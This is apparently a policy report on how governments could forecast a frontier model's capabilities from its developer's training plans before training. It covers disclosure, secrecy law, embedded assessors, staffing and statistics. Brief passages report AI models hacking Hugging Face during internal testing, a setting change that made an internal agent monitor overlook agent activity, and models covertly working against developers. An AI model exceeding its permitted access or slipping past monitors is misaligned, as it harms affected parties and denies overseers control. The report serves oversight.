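| Input | What the developer should report | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | Number used per token | Configuration files |
| Data | Tokens by source, and number of passes | Storage records and a random sample of documents |
| Post-training compute | Chip-hours for each type of task | The cluster's schedule |
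| Other models' outputs | Which models, and how many tokens | Logs from those models |
| Tools and computation in use | Agent software and budget per task | Running Model A with the same set-up |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Size of the gain, and scale of the test | Repeating one pair of small runs |
| Trial runs | Every run, including abandoned ones | The cluster's list of completed jobs |
| AI's share of the research | Experiments that agents ran without help | Agent logs and interviews with staff |

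### Existing designs for disclosure

*Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (Mulani and Whittlestone, 2023) set out an early design, a voluntary pilot in which leading companies would send the government "training run reports". A company would send the first report before training, ideally at least a month ahead, and fuller versions during training, before release and after release. Each report would cover the amount of compute, the training time, the results of capability tests, and the type, number and location of the chips. For Model B, the first report would be due by 1 February, leaving the forecaster four weeks.

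They argued that early access to a finished model could not replace these reports, partly because the reports would give the government some information before the model was trained. But there is no model to test before training, so the first report would mostly contain compute figures and the model's intended tasks. This information was a reasonable basis for a forecast in 2023.

Belfield's 2025 list covers more of the plan. It builds on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised in 2024 to assess risks "before and during training" as appropriate. Besides the items already mentioned, a company would state what capability level it expects, whether the model will approach any risk threshold, how it will monitor training and protect the weights, and who will test the model and for how many weeks. Asking for the developer's forecast goes well beyond the British pilot.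 But Belfield does not list post-training compute, algorithmic efficiency or trial runs as separate items, and without them an official would have trouble judging whether the forecast is reasonable.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, propose that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's aspiration is for these documents to amount to full safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries.

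*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 in the Chinese financial press, gives the fullest description of the procedure. The documentation covers how the company trains the model to behave as intended, how it isolates the model and how it monitors it. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and separately assesses the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the argument. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a security vulnerability, the company carries out a plan to pause every related run.

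A safety case is an argument about safeguards and doesn't have to include a forecast, but it depends on one. A closed test environment that can contain a model with a 40-hour time horizon may not contain one with a 160-hour horizon, so whoever approves the isolation has assumed something about the model's abilities. A regulator could require the company to write down that assumption and submit it with the dissent report. Timing is another limitation, because the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and Model B's developer would therefore not need its documentation until July, rather than March.

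The guidelines also have no legal force. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* around its legal duties. The framework's risk process covers models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

California law relies on companies to disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and gives government bodies the power to verify it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, supports this approach. Verification is less developed than disclosure. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that developers write most of the disclosures themselves and that state law does not require them to undergo an audit. In September 2026, Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification.

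### False, incomplete and outdated plans

An auditor can compare the plan with the cluster's records after the training run, and an embedded assessor could do so during it. One low figure may be an honest mistake, but if a company understates its compute in five plans in a row, the forecaster should stop assuming its figures are accurate, and the regulator should consider a penalty.

Gaps in a plan are more common than lies, since a company may not know in January how much reinforcement learning it will do in July. In that case, it should give a range. If it gives nothing, the forecaster could assume the most that the hardware allows, which for Model B's post-training is 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This assumption gives the company a reason to answer, but it also pushes the forecast above what the forecaster believes, so the published result should include a second figure without it.

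Plans also change. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted an updated report at each stage but did not specify what size of change should require a new one in between. A workable rule might require a new filing when any of the following happens:

- effective compute, including post-training, rises by more than 25%
- the developer adds training data from a stronger model, or practice tasks related to a capability threshold
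- a trial run or checkpoint gives a result outside the range that the developer predicted

The 25% should count from the last plan the government body assessed. Otherwise, a company could make three increases of 24%, each below the limit, and almost double the run. The limit uses effective compute, so both better training methods and more chips count toward it. A change of supplier or a delay of a few days would not require a filing.

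Suppose that on 10 May the developer's agents find a method that makes reinforcement learning twice as efficient, and the company decides to use it for Model B. The January plan is now out of date. If the rule requires the new filing before the affected stage begins, the forecaster could receive it in May and revise the forecast before post-training starts in July.

### The burden on developers

Belfield expects the burden to be small, because a company about to start a frontier run already knows when, where and how it will train the model, and should already have predicted its capabilities. Pretraining Model B, for example, costs about $1.1 billion at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Ten engineers who each cost $1 million a year could spend a month on the disclosure for less than 0.1% of that.

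Waiting for officials can cost a developer far more than filling in a long form, since 200,000 idle chips cost about $67 million a week. A fixed deadline for the government's questions would therefore protect developers better than a shorter list of inputs. Belfield's argument is also weaker for internal experiments, whose results may be spread over hundreds of runs that nobody has written up. The forecaster could reduce the work of compiling them by taking the raw logs. Mulani and Whittlestone add that several agencies should not ask for the same information, since duplicate requests may reduce the amount and quality of what companies share.

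Mulani and Whittlestone also worried that disclosure could discourage companies from running tests that might reveal risks. They suggested assurances about how the government may use the information, and possibly some protection from liability. Companies may avoid trial runs for the same reason, choosing not to train a small model if a bad result would lead to stricter security for the large one. A regulator could also specify a minimum set of trial runs, so that a company could not skip them to avoid an unwelcome result.

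## Keeping training plans secret

If Model B's developer answers every question, the forecaster will hold a file in February that rivals, foreign states and investors would like to read. A company that expects the file to leak will disclose as little as the law allows, so poor protection also makes the forecast worse.

### What a leak would cost

Rivals would gain most from the training methods. If the file describes a method that halves the compute a model needs, a company planning a $1.1 billion pretraining run like Model B's could get the same result for about $550 million. Records of failed trial runs would also help by showing rivals which ideas to skip. Some of this knowledge is never written down. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of how engineers improve an agent's performance. Someone who works beside those engineers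 can learn this and take it to a new employer without copying a file.

A foreign state trying to steal the weights would look for the location of the chips, the security around them and the date of the first capable checkpoint. Investors would care about the schedule, since a delay to a run of this size could move the share prices of the developer and its suppliers. The regulator's forecast could also move those prices if a high probability could delay the run. People suing the developer might also want the file, for example copyright holders looking for their works in the training data.

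Developers tend to be most secretive about the items that would improve the forecast most. The grades below are rough judgements, based on how much each item could change the forecast for Model B.

| Item | Value to the forecast | Sensitivity | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial-run results | Very high | Very high | Rivals |
| Size of the efficiency gain | Very high | High | Rivals |
| Post-training compute and tasks | High | High | Rivals |
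| AI's share of the research | High | High | Rivals, investors |
| Tools and computation per task | High | Moderate, then low after release | Rivals |
| Data sources | Moderate | High | Rivals, copyright holders |
| Parameters and tokens | Moderate | Moderate | Rivals |
| Training compute | Moderate | Low | Investors |
| Dates | Low | Moderate | Investors, thieves |
| Location and security of the chips | Low | Very high | Foreign states |

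Tools and computation per task are an exception, because customers will see many of these details in November anyway. The forecaster can also reduce the risk by asking for less, such as the size of an efficiency gain without the method. An inspector could look at the site's power supply and report only whether it fits the declared compute. A random sample of the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning may be enough. Charnock and colleagues, drawing on work by Apollo Research, note that such material is mainly a concern when a developer shares it in bulk.

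### What the law protects

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need to assess risk and use their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it.

These limits suit an inspection better than a forecast. The Commission would have to explain why it strictly needs the trial runs, which is difficult while no law gives it the job of forecasting. A forecaster also has to keep Model B's file until September to score the forecast, and probably for years afterwards to test new methods on it. Unless a law names those purposes, the developer could reasonably ask the Commission to delete the file in March. EU residents can also request the Commission's documents.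 The Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It is hard to predict how a court would weigh these interests for a potentially dangerous model.

The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. Offenders face dismissal, a fine and up to a year in prison, a modest penalty when the secret could save one rival $550 million. The Act applies to officers and employees, so it doesn't cover most outside contractors, and it may not cover people who have already left the government. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Act, but a company can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing its information unlawfully.

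Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 of the Act protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from someone else. Since *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information counts as confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to do the same. A training plan should easily qualify. The regulator's forecast has weaker protection because the agency calculated the 34% itself. The exemption probably covers that number only to the extent that releasing it would reveal what the developer supplied.

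British law protects companies' information less consistently. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information that a public body received in confidence. It also exempts trade secrets and information whose release would harm commercial interests, unless the public interest favours disclosure. The UK has no general offence like the one in the American Trade Secrets Act, although specific offences cover some regulators. For example, an official who improperly discloses company information obtained under the Enterprise Act 2002 can go to prison for up to two years. Passing trade secrets to a foreign power carries up to 14 years in prison under the National Security Act 2023. If an official gave Model B's efficiency method to a British start-up, prosecutors would have to rely on a broader offence, such as misconduct in public office.

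A law that sets up a forecasting body could close most of these gaps by creating a single offence that covers officials, contractors and former staff, and by stating clearly how long the body may keep a plan.

### Other agencies, courts and new employers

Article 78 allows EU authorities to exchange information with one another, and with foreign regulators under suitable confidentiality agreements. In the United States, an agency cannot use the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions to withhold records from Congress. Each transfer lets more people see the file. In most cases the forecaster could share the forecast and withhold the inputs. A security agency deciding how to defend Model B's data centre needs the 34%, the conditions behind it and the date, but not the efficiency gain.

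Courts can also order disclosure. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. They recommend that assessors notify the developer of any such demand and seek a protective order, which limits who may read the material. The forecaster would also have less to disclose if the developer stored the plan with a neutral third party and the forecaster kept only its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor could later use the hash to prove that the stored plan is the one the forecaster assessed.

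Staff who leave for a competitor are harder to control. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting and a cooling-off period, and cite a one-year rule that bars some senior American bank examiners from paid work for banks they supervised. A forecaster's knowledge of Model B would be most valuable to the developer's competitors, so the cooling-off period should cover work for every frontier developer. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an outside assessor could in some respects be a smaller risk than the developer's own engineers, who may be free to join a rival directly.

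The ban should be in a statute rather than a contract, because California, where several leading developers are based, voids most agreements that stop people from taking a new job. A one-year ban is probably long enough for Model B, since much of the plan will be out of date by early 2028, but the methods could stay valuable for longer.

### Four forms of access

The forecaster could read some of the file on the developer's premises instead of taking it all away, or it could work without seeing the raw records.

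| Form of access | What the forecaster learns | What can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Filed documents | The plan, and summaries that the developer has written | The whole file |
| Secure reading room | Full technical records | What readers remember, and notes that pass screening |
| Forecasting code on the developer's computers | Results calculated from raw records that no official reads | Whatever a rival can infer from the results |
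| Embedded assessors | Records, live systems and the unwritten views of staff | Know-how, overheard plans and notes |

Filing documents is the cheapest option and makes it easiest for several officials to check the plan. It also puts a copy of the plan on a government server, where its safety depends on the agency's security.

A reading room lets a forecaster read the file while it stays with the developer. Charnock and colleagues describe the rules for reading rooms that several industries already use. During European Central Bank inspections, the inspected bank gives inspectors a lockable office and read-only access to its systems. In patent cases, experts read source code on a secured computer at the offices of the owner's lawyers, who log each visit and allow no copies to be taken away. Model B's forecaster could read every trial-run report this way but would have to do the calculations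 in the room or take out approved figures.

Running the forecasting code on the developer's computers protects the trial runs best. The government body writes a program that fits a trend to the trial runs, and the developer runs it on the raw logs. Someone screens the results before they go to the government body, which receives nothing else. Researchers already analyse sensitive health records in a similar way. For Model B, the government body could receive the 20% figure from the earlier trial-run example without receiving the logs.

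Under this arrangement, the developer could leave out some runs or alter the program, so an official should watch at least one calculation and compare its inputs with the cluster's list of completed jobs. The developer also learns the forecaster's method and could choose trial runs that produce a low forecast. And because a program does the calculation, the forecaster has no chance to ask an engineer why one small model did unexpectedly badly.

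Assessors embedded in a company can ask its staff questions directly. They are also the most likely to learn things the company didn't intend to share, because they can overhear conversations in corridors and because internal chat channels mix safety discussions with business strategy. Escorts, company-managed laptops and separate offices reduce that risk but also slow the assessors' work.

For Model B, a combination would probably work best. The developer would file the compute, dates and model size, and apply the forecasting code to its trial runs. An embedded assessor would check that the code had received all of those runs.

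### Embedded assessors in practice

Charnock and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, set out the most detailed design. Assessors would have the same access to computer systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to give a reason for any refusal. The assessors would stay continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings it disliked, and the assessors would state whether the redactions mattered to their conclusions.

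The design builds on two short trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. The employee found that changing one software setting made the monitoring system mislabel an agent's activity and overlook it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's systems. A forecaster could similarly miss abandoned trial runs if a label in the job scheduler hid them. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during internal testing. The two organizations obtained extra records by asking, but they could not query the model involved.

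Apollo Research wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The next day it published its own design, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators would try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. The design deals with models that covertly work against their developers, but it would also fit a claim such as "Model B has an 8% chance of passing." The evaluator would then review the developer's forecast rather than make an independent one.

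Neither design includes capability forecasting. GovAI's comes closest, because it would have assessors judge whether today's methods of keeping models aligned will still work on models three, six and twelve months from now. Their evidence would include structured interviews in which staff make predictions, and records of how fast models are improving at research. A forecaster could use the same interviews to ask about Model B's time horizon.

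*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, states an important objection in its title and discusses how to make the results of such access useful. The objection applies strongly to forecasting, because someone who spends three months among a developer's engineers may come to share their expectations, and nobody outside could tell whether those were reasonable. Embedded forecasters should therefore record a dated probability before training begins, along with the evidence they saw and the evidence they asked for but did not get. Others could then score the probability against the tests in September.

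Access may also turn out to be narrower than a company promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months under "scoped rules of access", while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the programme but argued that it does not meet Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said it falls far short. By 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During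 AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite conclusion. A company that grants access voluntarily can narrow it at any time, so a government forecaster would need a legal right to stay and to see the records.

### Publishing a forecast built on secrets

The public cannot check a forecast from the number alone. The terms of Apollo's pilot, which Mowshowitz quotes, partly address this problem. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact evidence, but Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The same rule for employee statements would suit a forecaster, who might rely mainly on conversations with staff to learn how much research is done by AI agents.

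*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published in September 2026, also calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose the terms of their access. Companies want time to respond. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include a period to fix problems before publication. That makes sense for a security hole, but for Model B, a month's delay from the end of February would push publication past the start of training.

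A public summary could contain:

- the exact question, including the test, the elicitation and the date
- the probability, rounded to the nearest ten percentage points
- the method, and its record on earlier models
- the types of input that the developer supplied, refused or left out, and how the forecaster checked each one
- the developer's objections, in its own words
- a hash of the full forecast, and the date when the forecaster will publish more of it

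The summary should leave out the central estimate and the uncertainty, because anyone who has the probability and one of these can calculate the other. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

m = 160 × 2^(s × Φ⁻¹(P))

where Φ⁻¹(P) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share P of the curve below it. With P = 20% and s = 0.5, m comes to about 120 hours. A rival that knew the forecaster's method and Model B's compute could then work backwards to the developer's efficiency gain. The 20% alone reveals much less, since it also fits a central estimate of about 90 hours with an uncertainty of one doubling. The drawback is that readers cannot tell how much evidence lies behind the number until the forecaster publishes the rest, perhaps a year after release.

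Updates to a forecast can also reveal a developer's secrets. If the forecaster raised its published probability days after the developer's agents had found a better reinforcement learning method, rivals would know that something important had happened. Publishing updates on fixed dates would hide when it happened. Leaving out the developer's name would do little, because so few companies can afford to train a frontier model.

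If the forecaster shows the developer the full calculation, the developer can challenge the forecast because it knows its own inputs. Outsiders could apply the published method to public estimates of Model B's compute and ask the forecaster to explain any difference. If the matter goes to court, the judge could let only outside lawyers and experts who promise confidentiality see the secret inputs, as judges already do in British competition cases. An independent panel with the same access could review a sample of forecasts each year, including those that nobody challenged.

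### Which governments get to see the plans

A developer's home government may also object to disclosure. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report described in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

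The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). American developers can again give UK AISI early access.

The dispute lasted a few weeks and concerned finished models, some of which the companies released to the public that same week. A training plan is more sensitive because it describes methods the developer may never reveal. If the US government was willing to hold back a model about to go on sale, it might well object to British officials reading the plan for the next one. A four-week delay would use up all the time between a report on 1 February and the start of Model B's training.

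The United States can forecast its own companies' models if Congress gives an agency the power to ask for their training plans. The EU can attach conditions to selling in its market, which gives it some leverage even if the US government objects. The UK relies on voluntary agreements, so it would be in a weaker position. It could try to negotiate a treaty that guarantees access to plans, or settle for the American forecast and a description of its method. If it settled for the forecast, British ministers would be relying on the US government's judgement instead of the developer's.

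## The staff, tools and independence a forecasting body needs

A government that obtains the file on Model B under the European timetable has about five weeks to estimate a probability from it before training starts. It needs enough specialists to do this for several companies at once. They also have to be free to report a number the developer or a minister will dislike.

### Seven skills for one forecast

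| Skill | Task in the forecast for Model B |
|---|---|
| Scaling experiments | Judging whether a method that halves compute in small trials would still do so at 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Post-training | Estimating how much two months of reinforcement learning will add |
| Evaluation | Building the 40 secret intrusion tasks and measuring Model A on similar ones |
| Statistics | Fitting the trends and calculating the uncertainty |
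| Threat expertise | Deciding whether a 160-hour intrusion is the ability that matters, and who could use it |
| Forecasting | Finding comparable past cases, putting numbers on gaps in the evidence, keeping score |
| Law | Demanding missing records, protecting secrets, preparing for a court challenge |

Governments already employ statisticians, lawyers and security experts. People who have planned a frontier training run or its post-training are much harder to hire, because nearly all of them work for the developers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that this makes a revolving door between the government's evaluators and the companies almost unavoidable. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly. For example, an engineer who left OpenAI at the end of 2025 would have missed the return of large gains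 from pretraining.

The team needs a secure place to work on the file, software that runs AI agents on test tasks, and a database of past plans, forecasts and results. Some of the software already exists, such as Inspect, UK AISI's free evaluation tool.

### How many forecasts a year

If one specialist in each skill works on Model B for the full five weeks, the forecast takes 35 person-weeks. If each person works 44 weeks a year, 15 such forecasts would occupy about 12 people for a year.

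In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected how many models would exceed various compute thresholds. They estimated how much computing power the world would use for training and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. The first three rows below show the increase from one year-end median to the next. The last row covers models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far.

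| Models that need a forecast | New in 2027 | Forecasters | New in 2028 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 40 | 32 | 48 | 38 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 23 | 18 | 34 | 27 |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 | 6 | 17 | 14 |
| Within ten times of the largest | 16 | 13 | 15 | 12 |

A fixed compute threshold brings in more models every year. A threshold set relative to the largest model's compute keeps the workload steady, but it can miss dangerous models. If the ability to carry out a 160-hour intrusion is dangerous, it is just as dangerous in a model trained with a twentieth of the largest model's compute. A sensible compromise would be a full forecast for models near the frontier and a check of a day or two for the others above 10²⁶ FLOP.

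These numbers are uncertain. For 2027, the 90% range in the last row is 7 to 31 models, or 6 to 25 forecasters. Kumar and Manning counted only released models, but runs that a company abandons or keeps for internal use need forecasts too. Some of the models they counted, though, will come from countries where the forecaster has no authority. Sixteen five-week forecasts would take one team 80 weeks, and companies will not space their runs evenly, so the body needs at least two teams and some spare capacity for busy months.

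### The budget, and what governments have now

A body that handles 16 models a year might employ 13 forecasters, 12 people who build tests and run experiments, and 5 managers and support staff. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the full cost of a technical specialist in the US government at about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200. At that rate, the 30 staff would cost $10.5 million a year. IFP also allows roughly a tenth of staff costs for outside contracts, which would add about $1.1 million.

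The body would train some small models of its own. At $2 per chip-hour and the speed of Model B's chips, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $220,000. Three such runs and five with a tenth of the compute would cost about $0.8 million.

Testing costs more. Measuring one existing model, such as Model A, on 40 tasks with 20 attempts each takes 800 attempts, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed $500 per attempt. Doing this for all 16 forecasts would cost $6.4 million. The body could save money by making fewer attempts, but UK AISI has warned that cheaper tests can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

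The total is about $19 million a year, or $1.2 million per forecast. Pretraining Model B costs nearly a thousand times as much as one forecast.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could find the resources for this most easily. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Its technical staff already have other work, however, including testing models and researching safeguards.

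The American centre, which earlier bills and reports call CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and evaluates companies' models by voluntary agreement. Forecasting is arguably within its remit already, because one of its six teams assesses how the capabilities of AI systems "may evolve over time", according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. But its budget, which IFP put at about $15 million in May 2026, is too small to cover even the forecasting body. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, while IFP thought the centre needed $84 million to do all its existing tasks. At the end of September, none of the six teams was hiring.

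The European Commission said in 2024 that its AI Office would employ more than 140 people. They include lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office promotes European AI as well as enforcing the AI Act, so the number who could work on a forecast is much smaller.

Higher pay alone will not fill the posts, because citizenship and clearance rules also exclude candidates. Khan notes that special hiring powers let an agency recruit faster but do not close the pay gap with industry. CAISI accepts only US citizens. In Britain, security clearance can keep out experts who have not lived there long, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Still, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has recruited top technical people on lower salaries than companies pay. This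 is good evidence that a government can hire 30 specialists if the work is interesting enough, but weaker evidence that they will stay.

### When the forecast is late

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring the American centre to evaluate the most capable models before release, within a deadline set by law. If the centre missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that such a requirement binds companies only to the extent that the agency has the capacity to meet the deadline. When the agency is busier, more models are released without evaluation.

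A forecast before training would have the same problem. Suppose three companies file plans in January and the body has two teams. If the law lets a run begin when the deadline passes, Model B could start training on 1 March without a forecast. A developer could deliberately file in a busy month.

Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. For Model B, a two-week extension would cost about $134 million in idle chips, enough to fund the forecasting body for seven years. Developers therefore have a strong interest in a well-staffed forecaster. A levy on frontier developers could fund it, provided the law sets the amount and no company can withhold payment over a forecast it dislikes.

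A new body should also start small. Khan warns that agencies often underdeliver when they have to build several untried functions at once. In its first year, the body could forecast the three or four largest training runs, using one capability threshold, and add models as it hires staff.

### Who should employ the forecasters

Permanent staff are best for the core work because the same people can see their February forecast scored in September, and fewer outsiders read the plans. Khan makes a similar case for government evaluators in general. Licensed private assessors make sense when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Khan accepts that the number of assessments may grow and that a mix of officials and private assessors could then be reasonable.

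Contractors can start sooner, and some evaluation companies have more relevant experience than any agency. But many also work for the developers or hope to, so a contractor that gives Model B a 34% chance of crossing the threshold may harm its relationship with a future client. Contractors are a safer choice for building test tasks, because that work need not involve a particular company's plan.

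An expert on secondment works for the government temporarily and then returns to another employer. This suits people who would never take a permanent government job. American agencies can borrow staff from universities and from one another, although IFP considers these arrangements too piecemeal to staff even a minimal centre. An engineer on loan from a frontier developer would bring the rarest skills but should not see any company's file, because every file belongs to either the engineer's employer or a competitor. The engineer could still teach the permanent staff how post-training works.

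A shared international team would make better use of the few available experts, but the developers' home governments would have to let foreign officials read the plans. The dispute over British testing in September suggests they may refuse. It would be easier for governments to make separate forecasts and share test tasks, software and the scores of past forecasts. Three separate teams would also be less likely to all make a mistake that a single team might make.

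### Independence from companies and ministers

Cavanaugh and Camilleri observe that UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill. A forecaster that depends on goodwill would have to consider whether a high forecast might make the next company slower to share its plan. A statutory right to see the plan would therefore protect the forecaster's judgement as well as its access to information.

Gifts create a similar dependence. HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That may be a good arrangement for a research laboratory, but a forecasting body should pay for its own tests.

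An organisation's leaders can have personal conflicts too. Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, a British public research funder, intended to keep that post while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to the AI minister, the committee chair Chi Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. Onwurah asked whether the government would consider some conflicts too serious to manage through recusal (stepping back from particular decisions). Recusal would work poorly for the head of a forecasting body, because someone with ties to one company would have to step back from forecasts about that company and all its rivals. Senior staff should therefore have no current role at, or shares in, any frontier developer or major supplier.

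Political pressure is harder to remove. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a report by The Information that, in October, the Trump administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Being close to the president's staff could help a forecast reach the people who decide, but it could also expose the forecasters to pressure from officials who have already promised a company that its training run can go ahead. The forecasters should sign and date their probability before any minister sees it, so that ministers can reject the forecast but not quietly change it.

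### What a second forecast adds

A regulator who depends on the developer's data can still reach a different conclusion, because the same data can support different forecasts, such as the 8% and the 34% for Model B. Unlike the developer, the regulator also gains nothing from a low number. But if both rely on the same misleading trial runs, their forecasts will probably be wrong in the same direction.

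The value of the second forecast depends on how often that happens. Let s be the typical error of each forecast (its standard deviation), and let r be the correlation between the two errors. If r is 1, the forecasters always miss by the same amount in the same direction. If r is 0, one forecaster's error gives no clue to the other's. When neither forecaster is systematically too high or too low, the average of the two has variance

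(s² + s² + 2rs²) ÷ 4 = s²(1 + r) ÷ 2

The typical error is the square root of this. For Model B, s is one doubling of the time horizon. The table assumes that both forecasters have a central estimate of 120 hours.

| Correlation r | Fall in typical error | Range with a two-in-three chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 60 to 240 hours |
| 0.8 | 5% | 62 to 232 hours |
| 0.5 | 13% | 66 to 219 hours |
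| 0.2 | 23% | 70 to 205 hours |

The objection is nearly right about accuracy if the figure is 0.8, and clearly wrong if it is 0.2. The real figure is unknown because nobody has published pairs of forecasts to compare.

When the regulator's and developer's errors are only weakly correlated, averaging their forecasts can improve accuracy even if the regulator is less accurate. At r = 0.2, the simple average is more accurate than the developer's forecast if the regulator's typical error is up to 54% larger than the developer's. At r = 0.8, the regulator's error can be only about 11% larger. So if a government with limited funds decides to act on the average, it may gain more from making its forecast more independent of the developer's than from copying the developer's method a little more precisely.

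The regulator lowers r the most by using different evidence from the developer's. It can use results from several developers and from its own small training runs, although a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is 5,000 times smaller than Model B's. It can also experiment with post-training on models whose weights anyone can download. Using a different method helps too, so if the developer extrapolates from its loss, the regulator could extrapolate from the time horizons of earlier models.

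The regulator should record its own forecast before reading the developer's, because someone who has seen a figure such as 8% will tend to look for reasons to end up near it. The developer should therefore file its forecast in sealed form with the rest of the plan. Former employees of the developer should not lead the regulator's forecast, because they may bring the company's assumptions with them even if they have no financial interest.

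### What only the regulator can see

Model B's developer knows far more about Model B than any official will. Its engineers know which trial runs they trust, why one run failed and which part of the plan they expect to change. A forecaster with five weeks and secure access to the records would still miss much of this.

The regulator's one clear advantage is that it can see several companies' plans. Suppose its database contains six methods that halved the compute needed in small experiments but cut it by an average factor of only 1.5 in full-sized runs. Based on that average, Model B's effective compute would be about 7.5 times Model A's, rather than the ten times its developer expects. The developer may have only one or two comparable cases of its own. However, its engineers may know that the new method works differently from those six, in which case the average could be misleading.

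Governments already have part of this view for finished models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluations before release. Seeing the companies' plans would also tell governments what each company expected and what it put into the training run.

The forecaster must be careful not to reveal this knowledge when using it. An official who asks Model B's engineers whether they have tried a particular training method may reveal what a rival is doing. The forecaster should send every company the same questions and not discuss comparisons between companies with any of them. It will also have few comparisons at first, because each one requires a plan, a completed run and a test of the finished model.

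## Calculating the forecast step by step

At the end of January 2027, the forecaster has Model B's plan and about five weeks to estimate the probability that the model will reach the 160-hour threshold. The 34% quoted so far was based on a central estimate of 120 hours. A full calculation gives a central estimate of 114 hours and a probability of 31%. Every figure for Model B and its predecessors, including the growth rates and the uncertainties, is illustrative.

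### Choosing a reference model

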